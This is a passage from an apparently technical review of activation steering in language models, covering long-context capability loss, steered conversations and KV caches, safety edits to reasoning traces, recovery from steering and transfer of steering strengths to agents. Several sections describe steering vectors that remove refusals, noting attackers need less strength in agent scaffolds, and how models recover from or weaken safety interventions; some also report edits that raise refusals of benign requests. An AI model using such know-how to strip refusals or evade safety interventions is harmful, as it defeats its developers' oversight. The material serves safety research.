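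The loss from query-space steering is half a point on 1,000-token documents but 25 points on 16,000-token documents. An experimenter who tested only the shorter documents would have concluded that the method was harmless. This is the clearest evidence so far that a short test can miss a large capability loss. The model answers only one question about one document, so the loss doesn't require errors to accumulate over many steps.

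The steering also weakened as the context grew. At 16,000 tokens the model used quotation marks less than half as often as at 1,000. If a safety intervention behaved the same way, a long document or tool result could weaken it even if nobody intended an attack.

The algebra suggests why length might matter. Suppose the needle's score is 10 higher than the score of every other token. In a document with 1,000 other tokens, the needle gets

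e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + 1000) ≈ 96%

of the head's attention, and with 16,000 other tokens it gets about 58%. If steering narrows the gap from 10 to 8, these shares drop to about 75% and 16%. The same change to the scores does much more damage in the long document because the tail contains more tokens to absorb the attention.

This explanation is plausible but has not been measured. Luo and colleagues counted focus tokens in contexts of roughly 100 to 360 tokens, and they did not report attention weights for the long documents. SKOP removes the directions that should cause rerouting, so its better retrieval supports the explanation, but it still scores almost 10 points below the unsteered model at 16,000 tokens. The test also covers only one model, one formatting instruction and the simplest type of needle task. Its longest documents are a fifth as long as the average coding run in Meek and colleagues'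 study of reward hacking.

### Steering the residual stream is messier

Most safety interventions, including capping on the Assistant Axis, act on the residual stream. The derivation above does not apply to them, because changing the residual stream alters the keys and values as well as the queries. It also alters the input to the small neural network in each layer that processes each position separately. Luo and colleagues leave this case to future work.

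They do prove a result for an intermediate case, in which the same vector enters an attention layer's input at every position. Every query then shifts by αr_q and every key by αr_k. The shift in the keys adds the same amount, α⟨q, r_k⟩/√d, to the current token's score with every earlier token, so it cancels. The term that combines the two shifts cancels for the same reason. Within that layer, attention again changes only through the queries.

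The result is narrow because it assumes that the intervention shifts every token equally. Even then, the values shift too, and by the next layer each position will have changed differently. Capping violates that assumption immediately, because it moves some tokens a long way and others not at all.

The cancellation also requires every earlier key to have the same shift. In a conversation, steering may shift the keys of the model's replies but not those of the user's messages. The extra term then applies only to the replies and no longer cancels. Suppose a head splits its attention equally between the replies and the user's messages, and the extra term adds 1 to the score of each token in the replies. The replies' share of attention then rises to e/(e + 1), or about 73%.

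### Twenty turns with a steered model

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest published test of steered conversations. The researchers wanted to build steering vectors free of incidental differences between the examples. For instance, if most of the examples for a concept come from one topic, an ordinary vector also pushes the model towards that topic. Their method, *contrastive covariance steering* (CCS), subtracts the average over many concepts from the average for the target concept, then keeps only the directions along which the target's activations stand out more than those of the other concepts. In a check on ten concepts, taking about 90% of the examples from one group of topics cut the score of a vector without this filter by 46% and the score of CCS by 12%.

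For the conversations, the researchers used Qwen3-8B and five concepts: textures, pharmaceutical regulation, negative art criticism, mathematics, and islands and other places. The goal was to make the model bring the concept into its replies whatever the user asked about. They ran 30 conversations per method, six for each concept. Each conversation began with an ordinary instruction, followed by the same 19 follow-up questions, which referred back to the conversation without naming its subject so that they could follow any opening. The researchers tuned each method on the first turn, capped replies at 300 tokens and turned thinking mode off.

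Another language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for how much of the concept it contained and for how fluent it was. The table shows the share of replies that scored at least 1, averaged separately over the first three turns and the last three.

| Method | On-concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2% → 2% | 100% → 100% | 2% → 2% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
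| Linear-AcT | 66% → 59% | 83% → 76% | 52% → 37% |
| CCS | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| System prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |

Linear-AcT rescales and shifts activations to make their distribution resemble that of the target examples. The system prompt told the model to focus on incorporating the concept throughout its responses.

Steering and prompting failed in different ways. With the system prompt, the model stayed fully fluent but gradually stopped mentioning the concept. With contrastive activation addition, the concept stayed about as present as before, but the text degenerated into repetition. CCS preserved the concept best but still lost 15 points of fluency. The prompt is therefore the safer choice in this test for preserving capability, even though CCS ends with the higher combined score.

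CCS's lead over the prompt at the end, 80% to 71%, is also too small to rely on. The standard error of that gap is about 11 points if each conversation counts as one observation, and would be about 6 even if all 90 replies behind each figure were independent. The drop in fluency under contrastive activation addition, from 65% to 13%, is far too large to be due to chance.

Repetition can reinforce itself because language models tend to continue patterns in the transcript. The model also always output the most likely next token, which encourages loops, although the unsteered model remained fluent under the same setting.

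The size of the intervention may explain part of the collapse. Xenos and colleagues express strength as a fraction of the length of the residual stream vector at each token. When they tuned strength on single replies from Qwen3-8B, they chose 0.9 or 1.0 for contrastive activation addition on four of these five concepts, so the added vector was about as long as the state it changed. CCS needed only 0.5 to 0.7. If tuning on the first turn of the conversations gave similar values, the weaker vector was also added at higher strength, and a lower strength might have worked for more turns. Tuning on the first turn would not have revealed this, because the high strength scored best there.

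### Steered or recomputed caches

Xenos and colleagues kept the KV cache from turn to turn. Recomputing it each turn would also have been reasonable, and could have given different results. When a user sends a new message, the model needs keys and values for the whole conversation so far. The server can keep the ones it already has, or discard them and process the transcript again. Without steering, both options give the same keys and values apart from rounding, so the choice affects only speed.

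With steering, the outcome depends on which tokens the intervention changes:

| What the server does with earlier turns | Which tokens it steers | Earlier replies in the cache |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the cache | New tokens as the model writes them | Steered |
| Recomputes the cache | Every token in the transcript | Steered, almost exactly as before |
| Recomputes the cache | New tokens only | Unsteered |

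The earlier replies have the same wording in every row, but the rows differ in whether the model reads them through altered keys and values.

A common explanation for failures in long steered conversations is that the cache fills up with altered states. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) recomputes the cache at every turn, partly to rule this out. Xenos and colleagues' results fit the explanation but can't establish it, because repetitive text in the earlier replies would also damage later ones. Separating the two causes would require rerunning the same conversations with the cached states for the earlier replies recomputed without steering.

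The closest comparison is Berg and Kaiser's experiment, in which steered cache entries alone shifted a model's choice of zone. But the effect wasn't robust in Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family as Qwen3-8B, which was used in the 20-turn test. If the steered cache does affect Qwen3-8B's later replies, recomputing it without steering would probably make them more fluent but also weaken the concept. A developer who measured the capability loss with a recomputed cache and the safety benefit with a steered one could then get misleadingly good results.

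In deployment, which parts of the context are steered may vary without anyone choosing it. Many requests begin with the same text, such as a company's system prompt, and processing it each time takes a lot of computation. The serving library vLLM can therefore reuse cached keys and values across requests. According to *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025), it divides the cache into blocks and identifies each one by its tokens and all the tokens before it. The identifier doesn't include whether steering was applied. If a developer added an intervention to such a server and changed nothing else, a steered request could reuse unsteered states for the system prompt, or an unsteered request could reuse steered ones.

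Server traffic could also change an intervention's effect. *PrefixBench-H100* (2026) reports that vLLM's default block holds 16 tokens and that vLLM deletes the least recently used blocks when memory runs short. If a user then returns to an old conversation, the server must recompute the deleted blocks. An intervention that acts only on new tokens would not steer the recomputed ones, so the model would continue from unsteered states on a busy server but from steered states on a quiet one. Adding the steering settings to the block's identifier would stop requests with different settings from sharing blocks. Making the result independent of traffic would also require steering the same tokens during recomputation as during the original reply.

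*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* edits the cache once and tests the effect on single questions. In a conversation, the edit would last only as long as the cache, so a server that rebuilt the cache for the second turn would have to repeat the edit or continue without it.

### No task runs through the conversation

Xenos and colleagues' score doesn't measure whether the model stayed useful after the first turn. The judge rated relevance to the user's instruction only on that turn, because the later questions make sense only in context. A well-written paragraph about islands would therefore count as a success at turn 20 even if it ignored the question. The follow-up questions required the model to remember what it had said, but Xenos and colleagues didn't score whether it did. Lu and colleagues' test of capping on replayed conversations has the same gap.

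Luo and colleagues' retrieval test has right answers, but it asks a single question about a document the model didn't write, so the model never has to work with the consequences of its own steered replies. A 20-turn conversation with replies capped at 300 tokens contains at most 6,000 tokens of replies, less than half the length of the longest haystack.

A small change to the 20-turn test would cover much of this. The user could state a budget and two firm requirements in the first message, spend the next 18 turns planning a trip with the model, and then ask for a final itinerary that a program can check against all three. The researchers could run each conversation once with the old cache and once with a recomputed one. They would also need an unsteered run, since an 8-billion-parameter model may well go over the budget even without steering.

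## Steering models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace before its answer, and the answer depends partly on that trace. Steering can therefore change the answer directly, by altering activations while the model writes it, or indirectly, by changing the trace. The experiments on capping and on 20-turn conversations could not detect the indirect effect because the researchers had turned thinking mode off. Several studies from 2026 steered models that write a trace. Most of them measured whether the model refuses harmful requests, and few measured whether it still solves ordinary problems.

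### The trace can weaken steering or carry it

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the two effects in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model that learned to reason from the traces of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They took 100 harmful requests that the model normally refuses and steered it away from refusing. The result depended heavily on the trace:

- With the model's original trace left in place, most refusals survived.
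- With no trace at all, most refusals disappeared.
- When the model wrote a new trace under steering, nearly all of them disappeared.
- When the model answered from that new trace with steering switched off, about half disappeared.

The original traces tended to contain ethical reasons for refusing, and the model conditions on those reasons when it generates each token of its answer. This may be why steering the answer alone had a limited effect. Traces from steered runs tended to leave the reasons out, although Yang and colleagues didn't check this across all the examples. Berg and Kaiser found that passages from a steered run produced much of the effect by themselves when their models reread them.

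Replaying recorded traces and steering only the answers could save time, but in this test it would have badly underestimated the effect. This also suggests that a safety intervention acting only on the answer could fail if the trace already contains arguments for complying.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the original trace counteracts steering. Their comparison with the no-trace condition is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it lacks a control with no trace and no steering. The model learned to write a trace before answering, so removing it might weaken refusals even without steering. The study also covers only one model.

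### A single edit near the start

In *REACT*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) steered the same model and two smaller distilled ones toward safer reasoning. Their method changes the activations once, at the third token of the trace, and only if a gate classifies the request as harmful.

The first part is a safety direction. The researchers collected 170 pairs of responses, one safe and one unsafe, to the same prompts. They ran these through the model and subtracted the average unsafe state at the third token from the average safe one. In 123 of the pairs, the first three tokens were identical, so the states were identical too and contributed nothing to the difference. The researchers therefore trained the direction further on 32 of the pairs, minimising

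± N + λ‖δ‖²/d

for each response. Here δ is the direction, d is the number of entries in it, and N is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in the rest of the trace. The sign is plus for safe responses and minus for unsafe ones, so training makes safe continuations more likely and unsafe ones less likely. The last term discourages a large edit.

The second part is the gate. To build it, the researchers recorded the model's state at the third token for 450 harmful and 450 benign prompts and found the direction that separates the two groups' averages. They then set a threshold that let through at most 5% of the benign prompts in a development set.

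The third part is the edit itself:

h ← h + g(h)αδ

where g(h) is 1 if the gate opens and 0 if it doesn't. In the 8-billion-parameter model, this happens at layer 20. The model writes everything afterwards without further intervention.

The extra training matters mainly for weak edits. At full strength, a plain difference of averages worked about as well as the trained direction. At half strength, the difference of averages raised the share of safe responses to StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, from 31% to only 36%, while a trained direction raised it to 80%.

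### Safety gains and benign requests

The table shows the main results for the 8-billion-parameter model, averaged over three runs. A response counts as safe only if LlamaGuard, a separate safety classifier, labels both the reasoning trace and the answer as safe.

| | Safe on StrongREJECT (273 requests) | Safe on SORRY-Bench-derived set (450 requests) | Benign requests refused | Usefulness on benign requests (0–100) |
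|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 29.1% | 47.5% | 5.3% | 92.0 |
| Edit on every request | 82.1% | 75.1% | 10.7% | 87.4 |
| Gated edit | 82.1% | 75.0% | 5.4% | 91.9 |

The gated edit gained 53 percentage points on StrongREJECT and 27 on the other set. The larger gain is also more convincing, because the StrongREJECT prompts come from a different source than the training pairs. SafeThink, which monitors the reasoning trace with a safety classifier and revises its text, scored 8 and 6 points higher than the gated edit but needed thousands of classifier calls.

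The gated edit did little harm on benign requests, almost entirely because the gate left 1,430 of the 1,500 responses unchanged. These results therefore provide little evidence about how the edit affects a model's reasoning. Without the gate, the edit doubled refusals and lowered usefulness by 4.6 points. The requests were also general instructions of only 4 to 19 words. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this test leaves out maths, coding and harmless requests that are hard to tell from harmful ones.

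An early safety edit may have its worst side effects on those harder requests. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested methods that insert safety text into the trace. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, a short safety primer at the start cut compliance with harmful requests from 71% to 31%, but raised refusals of benign requests from 21% to 49%. Their benign requests must have been much harder than REACT's, because even the unmodified GPT-OSS-20B refused 45% of them.

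An agent might also trigger the gate more often than a chat user, because it can write a new trace at every step. The gate opened on 4.7% of benign requests, and at that rate it would open about nine times in a harmless 200-step task. The real number could be very different because the steps of one task resemble each other. The threshold, like the one for capping, was also set using prompts unlike code or tool results.

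### Early and late edits

Zhang and colleagues then removed the gate and moved the edit to other positions. They first trained a separate direction for each of the first five tokens. They later applied the third token's direction at nine positions, keeping its size fixed. The table shows the percentage-point gain in safe responses on StrongREJECT and the token that the unedited model most often wrote at each position.

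| Position in the trace | Usual token | Direction trained for that position | Direction trained for the third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Okay | +6.4 | +7.8 |
| 2nd | , | +40.9 | +55.2 |
| 3rd | so | +49.7 | +49.5 |
| 4th | I | 0.0 | +45.4 |
| 5th | 'm | −1.8 | +27.5 |
| 6th | | | +39.0 |
| 7th | | | +8.3 |
| 8th | | | +10.9 |
| 9th | | | +12.2 |

When each token had its own direction, the effect seemed to vanish after the third token, in large part because some of the directions were poor. Three repeats of the training for the fourth token gave gains from −0.5 to +28.6 points, whereas repeats for the third token all gave gains of about 49 points. A single good direction kept working through the sixth token and then lost most of its effect.

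This is good evidence that this particular edit works best early, but not that all late edits are weak. The researchers never trained a direction for the seventh token or beyond, and a longer intervention might work late even if a single edit doesn't.

The stage of the reasoning also seems to matter more than the exact token count. When the researchers forced the trace to begin with a neutral phrase such as "First," or "First, let me think," the best position moved to the fourth token after the phrase.

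The gains were smaller in other models. The same kind of edit at the third token raised the share of safe responses to StrongREJECT from 20% to 59% in a 7-billion-parameter distilled model and from 10% to 28% in a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Qwen3-8B already gave safe responses about 80% of the time. In a single run on that model, an edit at the first token raised the share by 5.9 points, and an edit at the fifth lowered it by 4.8 points. A frontier model that already refuses most harmful requests might also gain little.

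### The effect spreads through the next word

An edit to one token could affect the rest of the response through the KV cache or through the next word. Zhang and colleagues separated these with three versions of the edit at the third token:

| Version | Gain on StrongREJECT | Gain on the SORRY-Bench-derived set |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the state and let the model choose the next token | +50.7 | +27.3 |
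| Leave the state alone but insert the token that the edited model chose | +49.6 | +26.8 |
| Edit the state but force the unedited model's next token | −0.2 | +0.7 |

Changing only the next token reproduced about 98% of the gain, while keeping only the altered state had almost no effect. In one run the researchers checked, the edit changed the next token in 256 of 272 cases, always from "I" to "the", so the model's usual opening, "Okay, so I", became "Okay, so the". Perhaps "the" tends to lead into a description of the user's request, while "I" tends to lead into working on it.

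A separate measurement also suggests that the altered state fades quickly. When the researchers held the later text fixed and applied a smaller version of the edit, the change in the model's predictions was about 99% smaller one token later. Berg and Kaiser found that altered cache entries could shift a model's choice, but they had steered whole passages. Editing one token seems too little to have that effect.

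This is reassuring for long traces, because if the edit acts only through one word, altered states can't build up over thousands of tokens. Any loss of capability would then depend on how the new wording changes the reasoning.

The model may not need an activation intervention at all. The neutral phrases, meant only as controls, made it much safer without any edit. "First, let me think." raised the share of safe responses to StrongREJECT from 28% to 78%, close to the gated edit's 82%. A developer can insert a phrase without access to activations, although its effect on benign requests would need testing too.

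### Why the opening may matter most

One possible explanation, from Ri and colleagues, is that a model largely settles whether to refuse before it has written much of its trace. For each of four models (Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B), they trained a simple classifier to predict the final decision from the last layer's state at the first token of the trace. Given one request that the model would refuse and one that it would answer, the classifier ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time. The token itself was a poor predictor, often no better than chance.

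They also tested whether later reasoning could change the decision. They sampled eight traces for each prompt, cut them at different lengths and generated eight answers from each shortened trace. If q is the share of those answers that refuse, then

4q(1 − q)

measures their disagreement, from 0 when all eight agree to 1 when they split evenly. After only 20% of the trace, the average was already below 0.2. A value of 0.2 would arise if about one answer in twenty went against the others. But it could also arise if nearly a quarter of the cases were coin flips and the rest were unanimous, so later reasoning might still matter for borderline requests.

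The reasoning traces sometimes appeared to contain more deliberation than they did. From 15% to 34% of them switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. Most of these switches, 71% to 92% depending on the model, had no statistically significant effect on the final answer.

If a model mostly continues in the direction it starts in, an early change in wording should have a much larger effect than a late one. This fits REACT's results, but being able to predict a decision from a state doesn't mean that an edit there can change it. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a classifier got better at predicting harmful output between the third and fifth tokens, while edits with the fixed direction got weaker. Editing the first token also did little, even though Ri and colleagues could already predict the decision there. This is probably because the model always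 wrote a comma after the first token, so an edit there had almost no chance of changing the next word.

This may not hold for difficult maths. The prompt often contains enough information for a model to decide whether to refuse, whereas a hard calculation may depend on a result that the model derives thousands of tokens later. Ri and colleagues cite studies of reasoning tasks in which researchers could often read the final answer from early states on easy questions, but much less often on hard ones. An intervention late in a trace could therefore have little effect on refusals but still disrupt a proof.

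### Making the trace longer or shorter

Steering can also change how much a model reasons. Du, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior*, studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 on 200 school maths problems from GSM8K. They added a request for detailed reasoning to one copy of each problem and a request for concise reasoning to another, then averaged the difference in activations to get a direction for each layer.

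Adding the direction made responses longer and subtracting it made them shorter, roughly in proportion to the steering strength. Steering worked best in early to middle layers, 8 to 15 in the first model and 11 to 22 in the second.

The researchers traced how this happens with the logit lens, a technique that reads the states at intermediate layers as if they were the model's final output. After the block where they steered, the most likely words included "but" and "however", which tend to continue the reasoning, and "so" and "therefore", which tend to conclude it. Steering towards longer reasoning shifted probability from "so" and "therefore" to "but" and "however". In the last layers, it also raised the probability of words such as "Wait", which these models often use when they start to check their work.

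The model's language collapsed when the steering was too strong. Extending the intervention from the block of several layers to the layers next to it also made collapse more likely. Du and colleagues therefore kept the strength within a stable range in their other experiments. They measured response length and how often language collapsed, but not how often the answers were right.

A safety intervention could accidentally change how long a model reasons. Its steering vector might overlap with the direction for detailed or concise reasoning, for example because the harmful and harmless examples used to compute it led to traces of different lengths. Shorter reasoning would give the model fewer chances to find a mistake, and longer reasoning would use more compute and might reach a token limit. Zhang and colleagues limited responses to about 4,096 tokens and counted those with unfinished traces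 as invalid. On hard problems, a limit like that could make an intervention seem to harm reasoning when it had only made the trace longer.

Capping on the Assistant Axis might affect this process too. In Qwen 3 32B, the caps were applied to layers roughly 72% to 83% of the way through the model. "Wait" started to become likely at about that depth in the two smaller models, but larger models may be organised differently.

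### Scores on ordinary problems

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, tested a gated safety intervention on three small reasoning models and measured how much it reduced their capabilities. They defined twenty safety principles, such as privacy and child safety. For each principle, they averaged the model's states on safe examples and on unsafe ones, then computed the vector from the unsafe average to the safe one. When the model reads a new prompt, the method compares the model's state with both averages for each principle and adds that principle's vector if the state is closer to the unsafe average. The best version did this once, at the last layer, before the model began its reasoning trace.

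In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the intervention reduced the number of unsafe reasoning traces and answers by 41% on average. The model kept 97.7% of its average accuracy on GSM8K, the knowledge test MMLU and BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles. If its original accuracy was 70%, it lost about 1.6 percentage points. This was the best balance between safety and accuracy among the three models. The 1.5-billion-parameter version lost more accuracy on BBH, and MiMo-7B-RL-Zero lost more overall.

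Unless the loss was due to chance, the gate must have opened on some of these ordinary problems. This is plausible because both averages come from safety examples, and a maths problem may not be close to either.

Li and colleagues also tried adding the vectors repeatedly over the opening tokens. The smallest model was less safe with this method than with the single edit, and the 7-billion-parameter model could produce degenerate text even when its safety score was good. A judge that checks only for harmful content may rate nonsense as safe. All the reported rates in this comparison are multiples of 5 percentage points, which suggests that it used very few prompts, perhaps only 20.

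These results don't cover difficult problems that need a long reasoning trace. GSM8K is too easy to need one, and the single edit happens before the trace starts, so the scores are weak evidence of how intervening at every token would affect 20,000 tokens of reasoning. Zhang and colleagues did not test maths or coding. Yang and colleagues studied only refusal and compliance, as did Ri and colleagues.

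The missing experiment would test a safety intervention on problems such as competition maths or graduate-level science. The experimenters would choose the intervention's strength on other data and keep the intervention active for the whole trace. They would compare the model's accuracy with its accuracy when unsteered and when steered by the same amount along a random direction. They would also need to report trace length, the share of traces that reached the token limit and how often the language collapsed, because each could lower accuracy for a different reason.

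### Recovering from steering within one response

A model can sometimes recover while the intervention is still on. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, while steering them towards an unrelated topic. They took the steering vectors from sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features that often match a recognisable concept. They added one vector at every generated token, strongly enough to lower the average score of first attempts to about 30 out of 100.

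In one response, Llama 3.3 70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. The second attempt scored 75, although it still contained a stray reference to a law of optics.

Recovery like this was rare. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of its responses, and its last attempt was better than its first in 3.8%. In four smaller models, the last attempt was better in less than 1% of responses. The models never restarted in 7,892 responses without steering, so steering caused the restarts. But the researchers counted only explicit restarts, so they would have missed a model that drifted back to the subject without saying so.

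Steering also seems to make recovery harder. In a control experiment, McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model an opening that was already off topic. The model tried to correct itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those attempts succeeded. The steered model tried in 2% to 3% of cases and succeeded about half the time. Multiplying these figures gives a successful recovery in roughly 7% to 13% of cases without steering and 1% to 1.5% with it.

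This matters for long tasks because, in the simple model from Wang and colleagues, halving an agent's repair rate did nearly as much harm as doubling its error rate. Here, steering cut the repair rate by at least a factor of four. But the researchers chose steering strengths that ruined most first attempts, so a safety intervention at a sensible strength might have a much smaller effect.

The five models were ordinary chat models. Reasoning models check their work far more often, even without steering. In Du and colleagues' data, "Wait" appeared 535 times across 200 problems in one model and 1,553 times in the other. Counting restarts would therefore not be enough to measure recovery in reasoning models. An experimenter could plant a known error in a trace and see how often the model fixes it with and without steering.

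Recovery isn't always desirable, because a model might recover from a safety intervention. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the model cannot distinguish harmful steering from beneficial steering. They also found that prompting Llama 3.3 70B to stop and return to the subject if it noticed itself going off topic raised successful recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. Instructions in an agent scaffold to stay on task and check work might also increase recovery, and so weaken a safety intervention that worked well in chat.

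## The same steering strength in chat and in an agent scaffold

Researchers usually choose a steering strength by testing different values on single chat prompts. The extra text in an agent scaffold could change how strongly the same model responds to the steering vector. A strength that suits chat might be too weak to make an agent safer, or strong enough to make it refuse ordinary work.

Lucas Pinto, an independent researcher, compared the effect of the same steering strengths in chat and in an agent in the preprint *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*. In the first version, from July 2026, Pinto summarised each model with a single ratio. For the revision, Pinto tested a much wider range of strengths, found that the ratio changed with the strength, and replaced it with another measure.

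### The chat and agent conditions

Pinto computed refusal vectors in the standard way and added them at every token. In some tests the vector made a model refuse requests it would otherwise answer, and in others it removed refusals. The revision covers eight "cells", Pinto's term for combinations of a model and one of these two goals.

In the chat condition, the model received a request and a system prompt. In the agent condition, it received the same request, word for word, inside a ReAct scaffold, a common design in which the model writes a thought before each tool call. The tools were dummies that always returned the same results. The scaffold added 144 to 158 tokens, so the agent's opening prompt was only about 200 tokens long.

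Each cell used the same 200 requests in both conditions, and a refusal counted only if the reply was coherent. Pinto also repeated the tests with at least five random vectors of the same length and used these controls to screen out unreliable cells. Pinto did not subtract the random vectors' effects from the main results. Doing so would have left the conclusions unchanged in only five of the eight cells.

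The first version included a control matched on damage to the model's text predictions instead of on vector length. Pinto steered Qwen2.5-7B along a direction for wordiness, scaled to worsen those predictions about as much as the refusal vector did. This changed the refusal rate by 6.9 percentage points in chat and had no clear effect in the agent. The refusal vector had a larger effect in the agent than in chat, so the difference between the two settings doesn't seem to come from disruption alone.

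### Plotting the effect against the strength

Pharmacologists call a plot of a drug's effect against its dose a *dose–response curve*. For steering, the curve is usually S-shaped. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, derive a simple reason for this. If a model refuses with probability p, the log-odds of refusal are ln(p/(1 − p)). Under their assumptions, steering adds an amount proportional to the strength:

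ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) + aα

Here p₀ is the probability without steering and a measures how strongly the model responds. Suppose p₀ is 1% and a is 0.2. Strengths of 10, 20, 30 and 40 then give refusal rates of about 7%, 36%, 80% and 97%. The same increase in strength changes the refusal rate most in the middle of the curve and little at either end.

For each condition, Pinto fitted an S-shaped curve defined by its starting level, final level, steepness and midpoint. The midpoint is the *half-effect strength*, the strength that produces half of the maximum effect. To locate it, Pinto required at least five strengths, with the highest at least four times the lowest and the midpoint between them. In the first version's data, only one of the 25 sets of strengths that covered both conditions met these requirements.

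### Why a single ratio misleads

The first version's measure was

T = (effect of steering in the agent) / (effect of steering in chat)

so a T of 2 means that steering did twice as much in the agent. Pinto combined the results from a few strengths for each model and got values from 0.43 for Yi-1.5-9B to 2.00 for Gemma-2-9B. The conclusion was that agents amplify steering in some models and weaken it in others. Pinto also wrote that the direction of the effect could change, but the revision corrects this, because a T of 0.43 is a weaker effect in the same direction.

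The revision shows that T depends on the steering strength. Pinto examined T over the wider range of strengths in the five cells that had passed the screening by then. In all five, T was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. It ranged from 0.07 to 1.11 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.84 to 10.05 when Pinto steered Qwen2.5-7B towards refusal. Either model could therefore look more or less responsive in the agent than in chat, depending on the strength chosen.

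This follows largely from the shape of the curves. If an agent needs less strength than a chat model, there are low strengths at which the agent refuses often while the chat model barely responds to the steering, and T is very large. At high strengths both refuse nearly everything and T is close to 1, so a test at a high strength can miss a large difference. Llama had a T of 1.00 at a strength of 9 and Qwen2.5-7B had a T of 1.04 at a strength of 53, with overlapping confidence intervals, even though Llama needed more strength in the agent than in chat and Qwen needed less. Such overlap was uncommon. Pinto compared 80 pairs of results from models that differed in this way and found overlapping intervals in nine.

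However, a shift in the required strength can't fully explain Qwen's results. If the two curves had the same shape and maximum, Qwen's T would fall towards 1 but never below it, yet it reached 0.84. This may be because the agent's output breaks down, since Pinto reports that models stop following the scaffold's format at high strengths.

The same problem undermines the first version's evidence that directional ablation carries over from chat to agents more predictably than activation addition. In Qwen2.5-7B, addition had a T of 1.50 and ablation had a T of 0.93. But ablation had removed 56 points of refusal in chat, compared with 32 for addition. The unsteered agent refused about 61% of harmful requests in a related test. If that baseline also applied here, ablation could have removed at most 61 points in the agent, so its T could not have exceeded about 1.09. The revision lists the mismatch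 among its corrections.

### Half-effect strengths in the two conditions

Pinto replaces T with the difference between the half-effect strengths in the agent and in chat. This table shows the six cells that passed the screening. Each model has its own scale of strength, so only the percentages in the table are comparable between models.

| Model | Goal | Half-effect strength in chat | Half-effect strength in the agent | Agent as a share of chat | Range of T |
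|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Induce refusals | 4.84 | 5.85 | 121% | 0.07–1.11 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Induce refusals | 17.76 | 17.53 | 99% | 0.91–2.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Induce refusals | 33.01 | 20.64 | 63% | 0.84–10.05 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Induce refusals | 2,320 | 1,434 | 62% | not computed |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Remove refusals | 17.05 | 6.19 | 36% | 0.87–2.61 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Remove refusals | 17.88 | 12.38 | 69% | 0.59–3.88 |

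The confidence interval for the difference excludes zero in every row except Qwen2.5-3B. Llama is the only model that needed more strength in the agent, and its result is the least certain of those whose intervals exclude zero. When Pinto discarded the highest strengths, following a stricter rule in the study plan, Llama's difference stayed positive but its interval included zero. Pinto considers the sign reliable but warns against treating the size as settled, so the 21% figure is a rough estimate.

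In Qwen2.5-7B, the scaffold made it easier both to induce refusals and to remove them, so it seems to make the model more responsive to the vector in general rather than just more or less willing to refuse. This matters for attacks as well as safety interventions, because an attacker would need only about a third as much steering strength to remove refusals in the agent as in chat. A test in chat would therefore underestimate the danger.

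### What happens if a developer keeps the chat setting

Suppose a developer wants a model to refuse more often, picks a strength in chat and uses it unchanged in an agent. The log-odds formula gives a rough idea of the result. Assume that the unsteered model refuses 1% of these requests in both settings, and choose a in each setting so that the refusal rate reaches 50% at the half-effect strength in the table above. The agent's refusal rate would then be:

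| Refusal rate in chat at the chosen strength | Llama-3.1-8B agent | Qwen2.5-7B agent | Gemma-3-12B agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 32% | 33% |
| 50% | 31% | 94% | 94% |
| 90% | 74% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

These are illustrations, and the real curves appear to be steeper. In the first version's tests, one strength raised Llama's refusal rate by 22 percentage points in chat and by about 1 point in the agent. For Qwen2.5-7B, a strength of 24 raised the rate by 25 points in chat and by 92.5 points in the agent, on 159 requests that the model never refused without steering. A developer who reused the chat strength in the agent would therefore have barely changed Llama's refusal rate but made Qwen refuse nearly all of these requests.

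The Qwen result also contradicts the simplest reading of the formula, that a scaffold changes only the starting point p₀, not the response a. Qwen refused nothing in either setting before steering, so its refusal rates under steering should have matched. Pinto found that a had to be about 1.6 times as large in the agent as in chat to fit the results. This agrees well with the later finding that Qwen needs about 63% of the chat strength in the agent, since 1/1.6 is 0.625. But for a vector that made the model more sycophantic, the chat value of a also fitted the agent's behaviour, so the change in a may be specific to refusal.

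The bottom row of the table shows that a developer who chose a strong setting for Qwen or Gemma would give the agent about 1.6 times the strength it needed, and might not notice because refusal would be nearly complete in both chat and agent. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove that, in a simplified model, steering at small strengths raises the cross-entropy (the error in the model's predictions of text) in proportion to the square of the strength. If that held here, the excess strength would make this increase about 2.6 times as large, and raising Llama's strength by 21% to restore the effect would make it about 46% larger. However, strengths that change half of a model's answers may be far outside the range where the theorem applies, and Pinto did not measure how performance on ordinary tasks changes with strength.

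### A false result from collapsed outputs

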